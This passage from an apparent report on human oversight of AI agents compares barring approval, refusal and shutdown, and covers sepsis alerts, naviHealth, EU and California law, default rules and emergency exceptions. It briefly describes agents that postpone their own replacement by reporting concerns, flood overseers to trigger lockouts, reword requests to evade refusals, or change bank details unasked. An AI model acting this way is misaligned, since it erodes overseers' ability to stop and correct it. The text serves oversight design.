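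A single unverified report should trigger only a short hold, and a longer hold should require evidence. The company should record who or what triggered each hold. A person who reports a suspicion in good faith shouldn't be punished for being wrong, but a source that has raised 30 false alarms deserves less weight than one that has raised none.

An AI agent might also trigger a restriction, deliberately or not. Under Sato's protocol, a run of trivial requests that deserve quick approval could help lower the manager's readiness score until the software locks all approvals for half an hour. In the cautious setting they tested, Hossain and colleagues' software blocks an action whenever its records are incomplete, so anyone who can damage the records can halt the work. In Gomez's experiment, an agent can postpone its own replacement by reporting a concern. To limit such delays, the company could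 allow one fixed-length pause per decision and reopen the matter only if the agent presents new facts.

These restrictions still delay honest overseers. A pharmacist may have a patient in severe pain while the safe's timer runs, and an accounts manager may need to pay an electrician before a cold store thaws. The company could let the manager pay up to €1,000 a day immediately. With a 50% chance that the manager gives in, a threat would then gain a criminal €500 on average. That would deter someone for whom making the threat in person carries a €2,000 risk, but not someone who can send threats for €10 each. If the company also adds an emergency exception for larger sums, the manager shouldn't be able to use it alone, because a criminal could demand that the manager declare an emergency.

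## Keeping refusal, shutdown and emergency exceptions available

Most of the restrictions described so far stop the accounts manager from approving a payment. A company could also stop the manager from refusing one, perhaps because a previous manager held up good invoices for weeks. It could also allow only the finance director to shut the agent down. If the manager can't approve the €18,400 invoice, the money stays in the company's account and somebody else can release it tomorrow, but if the manager can't refuse it, the money goes to whoever owns the new bank account.

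### Barring approval and barring refusal

This rough comparison uses the earlier costs of €500 on average for a harmful approval and €5 for a wrongful refusal, at a company that handles 1,000 requests a month. The last column adds a month in which a criminal has compromised the agent.

| Rule | 2 harmful requests | 20 harmful requests | 100 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager decides | €650 | €6,050 | €30,050 |
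| Nobody may approve | €4,990 | €4,900 | €4,500 |
| Nobody may refuse | €1,000 | €10,000 | €50,000 |

In the quiet month, barring refusal costs only a fifth as much as barring approval, because nearly everything a reliable agent proposes is sound. The case against barring refusal therefore depends on costs in the bad month. A ban on approval can cost at most €5,000 here, the price of refusing all 1,000 requests. The cost of a ban on refusal depends on what the agent proposes, and the company employs an overseer largely because it can't be sure what that will be.

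Wrongful refusals are also easier to discover and correct than wrongful approvals. An unpaid supplier will call, and the company can then pay. But if the company pays €18,400 to a forger, it may notice only when the genuine supplier asks for its money.

Barring shutdown is riskier than barring refusal, because a refusal stops only the one action that the agent has escalated, while a shutdown also stops the actions that it doesn't escalate. If the manager discovers that the agent has been changing suppliers' bank details without asking, refusal won't help because there is no request to refuse.

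### When waiting does harm

The possible losses in this example are small only because delay does little harm. In medicine it can do much more, as the four delayed treatments in the Philadelphia trial showed. Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is a harder test because it can kill within hours. In *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis*, Seymour, Gesten and colleagues (2017) studied 49,331 patients at 149 hospitals in New York State. Each extra hour before antibiotics was associated with 4% higher odds of dying in hospital. The researchers found no clear link between deaths and the time taken to finish giving intravenous fluids. They didn't assign the delays at random, so differences in how sick patients were, or how hard they were to diagnose, may explain part of the pattern.

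Suppose software flags a patient for sepsis and proposes treatment, and the hospital is deciding whether to let nurses refuse it. As with blocks on drug alerts, barring refusal does less harm than allowing it only if missing a needed step is more than N times as harmful as taking an unnecessary one, where N is the number of correct refusals for each wrong one.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a model sold by Epic, a large supplier of medical records software, on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. At the threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of the stays, and only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. It also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as hospitals should before using it.

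If nurses refused these alerts at random, 12% of their refusals would be wrong, and barring refusal would be worthwhile when a missed step did more than about seven times the harm of an unnecessary one. If the nurses' own observations cut the share of wrong refusals to 3%, a missed step would have to do more than 32 times the harm. A blood test could meet even that threshold, because it does little harm and may reveal an infection that would otherwise kill. A large dose of fluid might not, because it can injure a patient whose kidneys have failed.

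The hospital should therefore set a separate rule for each action the alert calls for. It could require the blood test and an immediate call to a doctor, but let the nurse withhold the fluids until the doctor arrives. A company could treat an urgent invoice the same way by having the agent prepare the payment and call the supplier while the money stays on hold.

### Nurses and sepsis alerts

*When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (Wall Street Journal, 2023) describes a case involving Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California. An alert flagged one of her patients for sepsis. Beebe was sure it was wrong, because the patient had leukaemia, which can cause similar blood counts. Hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis procedure unless a doctor agreed to override the alert, and Beebe said a nurse who overrode it wrongly could face discipline. She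 drew blood from the patient, who turned out not to have sepsis.

The hospital said such alerts are a starting point and clinicians make the final decision. Both accounts can be true, because the clinician who makes that decision may be a doctor. But the nurse at the bedside, who had noticed the mistake, could not act on it alone.

The Associated Press reported a more dangerous case from Nevada in *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025). The computer flagged a patient for sepsis, and the procedure called for a large dose of intravenous fluids. The nurse, Adam Hart, saw that the patient was on dialysis and warned of the risk to the kidneys. A supervising nurse told Hart to follow the procedure anyway. The patient got a slower infusion only because a nearby doctor stepped in.

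These are individual accounts, and Beebe was also a nurses' union representative. The Journal cites a survey of 1,042 nurses by National Nurses United, a union that campaigns for limits on such software. About a quarter said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they thought were bad for patients, though the survey doesn't show how often they were right. Of that quarter, 17% said they could override the software, 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31% said they couldn't override it at all.

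Requiring a doctor's agreement is a forced referral, which can be sensible when a doctor is available within minutes. It works badly if the proposed treatment goes ahead while the nurse looks for one. The hospital could instead let the nurse pause a risky step at once and require a doctor to confirm or cancel the pause within, say, ten minutes.

### Case managers at naviHealth

An employer can also restrict its staff without changing the software. The insurer UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth managed stays in nursing homes and rehabilitation centres for older Americans, and used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how many days each patient would need. In *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (2023), the health news site STAT reported that managers told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the predicted days in 2022 and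 within 1% in 2023. Former employees said that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days.

For a predicted stay of 17 days, a 1% margin is about four hours. If the company averaged the target over a case manager's patients, one patient could stay longer, but only if others left early. Either way, someone who read the software's permissions would conclude that case managers were free to disagree with it.

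UnitedHealth replied that it did not use the tool to make coverage decisions. It said the tool was a guide for telling families and carers what help a patient might need, and that coverage depended on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. Patients' families sued in November 2023. In February 2025 a federal judge let claims based on the insurance contract continue, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

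In February 2024, the US agency that runs Medicare told insurers that they may use an algorithm to help predict the length of a patient's stay, but may not end the patient's care based on that prediction alone.

An auditor should read the overseers' performance targets as well as the protocol. If an accounts manager loses a bonus for refusing more than 1% of an agent's payments, the manager has a financial reason to approve payments they should refuse. The company could instead check a sample of the manager's approvals and refusals, and reward the manager for correct decisions of either kind.

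### What the law requires

No general law protects the manager's power to refuse an ordinary invoice. The main legal limits apply to decisions about people, such as whether to reject a job applicant when an AI system recommends it.

Article 14(4) of the EU's AI Act requires that the human overseers of a high-risk system be able to decide not to use it in any particular situation, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or a similar procedure. These powers let overseers reject or stop what the AI does, but the list doesn't include a power to approve it. An employer can therefore delay approvals, or require two people for them as the Act itself does for biometric matches, without removing any of the listed powers.

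The Act grants these powers "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for argument about conditions on their use. Article 14 requires the system's provider to make oversight possible. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation that uses the system must give its overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but may organise its own staff. Requiring a recruiter to get a colleague's agreement before overriding a rejection might still satisfy both articles if the colleague answers within a day and the applicant loses nothing by waiting. If nobody in the organisation can override the rejection, neither article is satisfied.

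According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, these duties start on 2 December 2027, the same date as the biometric check, for systems used in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. For AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific laws. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Europe's data protection authorities say in their guidelines that human involvement must be more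 than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

A restriction on staff can change the legal status of a decision. If a bank's loan officers can approve or reject applicants whatever the software recommends, a human is deciding, but if the bank forbids them to depart from the software's score, the decision is probably automated, even though an officer signs every letter. In the SCHUFA case (2023), which concerned a German credit agency, the EU's highest court similarly held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

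California uses a similar test, but to determine which technology it regulates. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that its rules cover technology that makes significant decisions without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. The law firm Faegre Drinker quotes the rule as requiring that authority to be based on the reviewer's own analysis. A recruiter who may only confirm the software's rejections would not meet these requirements.

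California doesn't forbid a business to use such a recruiter, but the business must then meet the requirements for automated decisions by 1 January 2027. According to the National Law Review, it must tell people in advance how the technology works and, if a reviewer lacks the authority to overrule the output, describe what that reviewer does. It must also let people opt out, with some exceptions, such as for businesses that offer an appeal to a human, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency. The agency dropped insurance from its list of significant decisions before adopting the rules, so they may not cover an insurer's decision to stop paying for a patient's stay.

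English law has a much older rule that a public body given discretion by Parliament may adopt a policy but may not "fetter" its discretion by refusing to consider exceptions. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), the government had a policy against paying grants for items costing less than £25 each. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the policy because an authority may apply a general rule as long as it is willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

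An official also can't hand the decision to someone else without legal authority. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), the minister had a policy of refusing permission to dig gravel on certain farmland unless the agriculture minister withdrew an objection. The court overturned a refusal made under this policy because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. By the same reasoning, a council that told its housing officers always to follow an AI's recommendation would risk having its decisions overturned, even if the recommendations were good.

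| Law | Restrictions it probably allows | Restrictions it probably doesn't allow |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Delays, conditions or a second person for approvals | Rules that leave nobody able to override or stop the system |
| GDPR, serious decisions about people | Limits that still let a reviewer change the result | A duty to follow the score, unless an exception applies and the person can obtain human intervention |
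| California, significant decisions | Any of these limits, but a reviewer without authority triggers notices and other duties | None solely because it limits the reviewer |
| English public law, statutory discretion | A firm policy that is open to exceptions | A policy without exceptions, or automatic adoption of someone else's view |

A hard stop on approvals is the easiest restriction to defend under European law, but it can still be unlawful for an English council. If a council's software blocks grants to anyone who has lived in the area for less than a year, the council needs a person who can consider unusual cases and make exceptions.

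### Written reasons for stopping an agent

Sato's Human Escalation Mechanism makes it harder to stop an agent than to approve most of its actions. The software rejects an order to end the session unless the overseer writes a rationale and a separate "safety basis". It requires written reasons for approvals only in medicine, aviation and nuclear work. For example, an accounts manager can approve an €18,400 payment with a click, but has to write two explanations to shut down the agent that proposed it.

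The requirement would mostly slow down honest overseers, because a malicious one could type anything. The argument for it is that a careless or malicious shutdown could interrupt a lot of good work. Ending a session revokes the agent's authorisation, and if no other session is working on the same mission, the software starts to shut down the mission too.

The name "safety basis" may also mislead people. Sato defines it as the "safety or risk basis" for ending the session, so a manager could cite wasted money as a risk. But a manager who hasn't read the definition may think only a danger counts.

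The software's attempts to detect emotional strain in overseers create another obstacle to ending a session. If the software has warned of such strain, the draft recommends mentioning the warning on the form for ending the session. The overseer can still end it, but someone who is upset because an agent has just done something alarming may hesitate on seeing their state of mind questioned.

An overseer also can't use the termination response unless an escalation is open, because the software rejects any decision that doesn't refer to a pending request. If the manager notices between requests that the agent is misbehaving, the operator must intervene another way, such as suspending the agent's mission, which opens an escalation. Another Internet-Draft, *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks* (Wu, 2026), sets a simpler standard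 by describing mechanisms for terminating agents "at any point, for any reason".

Sato presents the power to end a session as one way to meet the AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to reject an output. But the Act lists rejecting an output and stopping the system as separate powers, and a manager who must end the whole session to refuse one payment has only the power to stop the system. Sato's draft also cites Article 14(3)(e) to support the required safety basis, although paragraph 3 has only points (a) and (b). Sato says the draft isn't legal advice, and a compliance officer should check its legal references against the Act.

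An agent should also not be able to get around a refusal by repeating its request. After an overseer declines a request for clarification, the agent may not try the same action again in that session unless it states a "materially distinct" goal. The software can test this by checking that at least 30% of the wording has changed, but an agent could pass by rewording the description of the same payment. For payments, the software should instead compare the recipient, the amount and the invoice number. The rule also covers only clarification requests, not requests to confirm an action.

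Under a better shutdown rule, the agent would obey the order immediately, and the person who gave it would explain why afterwards, for example by the end of the next day. The company could let many people stop the agent but require two people to restart it. European safety rules for machinery similarly separate stopping from restarting. Releasing an emergency stop button must not restart the machine, only make a restart possible.

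The agent also needs a safe state to stop in. If somebody shuts an agent down after it has paid 60 of 200 salaries, 140 people are still waiting for their money. The company should decide in advance who finishes such work by hand, so that nobody hesitates to stop a faulty agent for fear of leaving work unfinished.

### When nobody answers

A time limit with a default can take away the power to refuse without anyone intending it. There are four basic defaults.

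| Default | What happens to the invoice | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | It stays on hold | It may stay there indefinitely |
| Pass on | The next person on the list receives it | The last person on the list may not answer either |
| Stop | The agent's session ends | Unrelated work stops too |
| Approve | The agent pays it | Silence has the same effect as consent |

With the costs above, approving unanswered requests costs less on average than holding them if fewer than about 1% are harmful, so approval can look attractive as the default for a reliable agent. Suppose two of the month's 1,000 requests (0.2%) are harmful and 50 requests go unanswered. If the harmful ones arrive at random, the default will still approve at least one of them in about one month in ten.

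A forger who knows the rule will choose when to send invoices. If both forged invoices arrive on a Friday evening, they are among the 50 unanswered requests, 4% of which are now harmful. Approving all 50 costs €1,000, while holding them costs €240. An AI agent could produce the same pattern without planning to, if it learns that requests go through more often at night. Approval by default is therefore suitable only for actions the company can easily undo, such as saving a draft.

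Passing the request on to the next person is usually better than letting it wait, but it takes time. If three people each have an hour to respond and can postpone once, as Sato allows, a request could take six hours to get through the list. That may be acceptable for an invoice but not for a patient with sepsis, so an urgent request should go to several people at once, and the first refusal should put the action on hold.

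Sato allows all four defaults and requires the operator to choose in advance. If no one on the list answers, the software must suspend the action, or end the session if the operator has chosen that instead. A request for someone's consent to use their personal data counts as denied if they don't reply. The software can never approve by default an action that the operator has labelled "high-value", or one that the operator's policy sent to a human. It must check any other automatic approval against policy.

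Even with these limits, the draft doesn't explicitly bar automatic approval when the agent has asked for help. An operator could set up a system in which an agent reports that it isn't sure about a payment, nobody answers, and the payment goes ahead. An auditor should look for this setting and check that the company has labelled payments as high-value.

An overseer can also have less time than the stated limit. By default, the software sends reminders after five minutes of inactivity, and after the third unanswered reminder it treats the overseer's time as used up. A manager with an hour to decide could lose the chance after 15 or 20 minutes, perhaps while on the phone with the supplier. If the system were set to approve the payment when time ran out, the payment could go through before the call ended.

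The draft also lets the software end a session when nobody answers. It mentions no written reason for that case, though an overseer who answers must give one.

### Who may use an emergency exception

If a company never restricts the overseer's ability to refuse a request or shut the system down, it needs emergency exceptions only for its limits on approvals. For example, a five-day block on payments to new accounts needs an exception so that the overseer can urgently pay an electrician the company hasn't paid before to keep a cold store from failing.

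The accounts manager should be able to request an exception but not grant it alone. The company could name six people and require any two of them to agree, with at least one on call at night. The agent should not be able to invoke the exception. It may report that the temperature in the cold store is rising, but a person should check the thermometer.

A hospital may have to let one person act alone. If a patient could die while a nurse looks for a second signature, the clinician at the bedside should be able to override the block and explain later. This raises the risk of misuse, so the review should come sooner.

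Sato's draft has no emergency exception to the half-hour lock on a tired overseer's approvals. It requires a second person on the list to receive requests during the lock. If more than 40% of the requests that lowered the overseer's score came from a single agent session within the last 15 minutes, the software must raise an alert instead of imposing the lock. This is meant to stop an attacker from triggering the lock with a flood of requests. But a company with only one invoice agent could meet that condition almost every time, so the lock might never protect it from a tired manager.

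### What to record and when to review it

The AI Act contains a model for reviewing an exception afterwards. Under Article 26, police who use facial recognition on recorded images to search for a suspect must request authorisation in advance or within 48 hours. The request goes to a court, or to an administrative authority whose binding decisions a court can review. If the court or authority refuses, the police must stop immediately and delete the personal data linked to that use. They must also document each use in the police file and report every year on their use of these systems.

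The article sets a 48-hour deadline for the request but none for the answer. A company that copies this approach should set deadlines for both. A payment should be reviewed by the next working day, because a bank is more likely to recover money that left recently. The reviewer should be someone who neither requested nor granted the exception.

The record should show what the agent did, which restriction it bypassed, who asked for the exception, who approved it, what evidence they had and why the action couldn't wait. The reviewer then adds whether the emergency was real and what happened next. The AI Act requires organisations to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. Sato recommends at least 14 months, which would let a company compare one December with the previous one.

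### How often is too often

The number of exceptions means little until the company knows how many were justified.

| | Mostly justified | Mostly unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | The restriction and the exception both work | A few people need training or closer supervision |
| Frequent | The restriction is too broad | The exception is too easy to obtain |

Suppose the five-day block stops 60 payments a month, and the company expects about two of them to be real emergencies. If emergencies arise independently, the chance of six or more in a month is only about 1.7%. Six exceptions in a month should therefore prompt the company to examine the rule without waiting for the annual review. If five of the six were payments to emergency repair firms, the company could approve a few such firms in advance and keep the block for everyone else.

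The cost of each exception gives another limit. If the block prevents one €18,400 forgery a year, it saves about €1,530 a month. If each exception takes €40 worth of two people's time, about 38 exceptions a month cancel the savings. The company should act long before then, because people who grant an exception every day will probably stop reading the requests.

A Norwegian hospital let staff open patient records outside their normal permissions if they gave a reason. Røstad and Edsberg (2006) found in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* that staff used this route too often for it to count as an exception. Many chose a ready-made reason or typed an uninformative one, and the log was so large that nobody could realistically check it for misuse. The informative reasons were still useful because they showed which kinds of access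 the hospital should have allowed normally.

An exception that nobody uses also needs investigation. If the company expects two emergencies a month, the chance of having none in two months is less than 2%. Staff may not know that the exception exists, as with the North Carolina doctors who were unsure about refills, or they may fear blame for using it. The company can find out by staging an emergency at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and timing how long staff take to reach two people who can release the payment.
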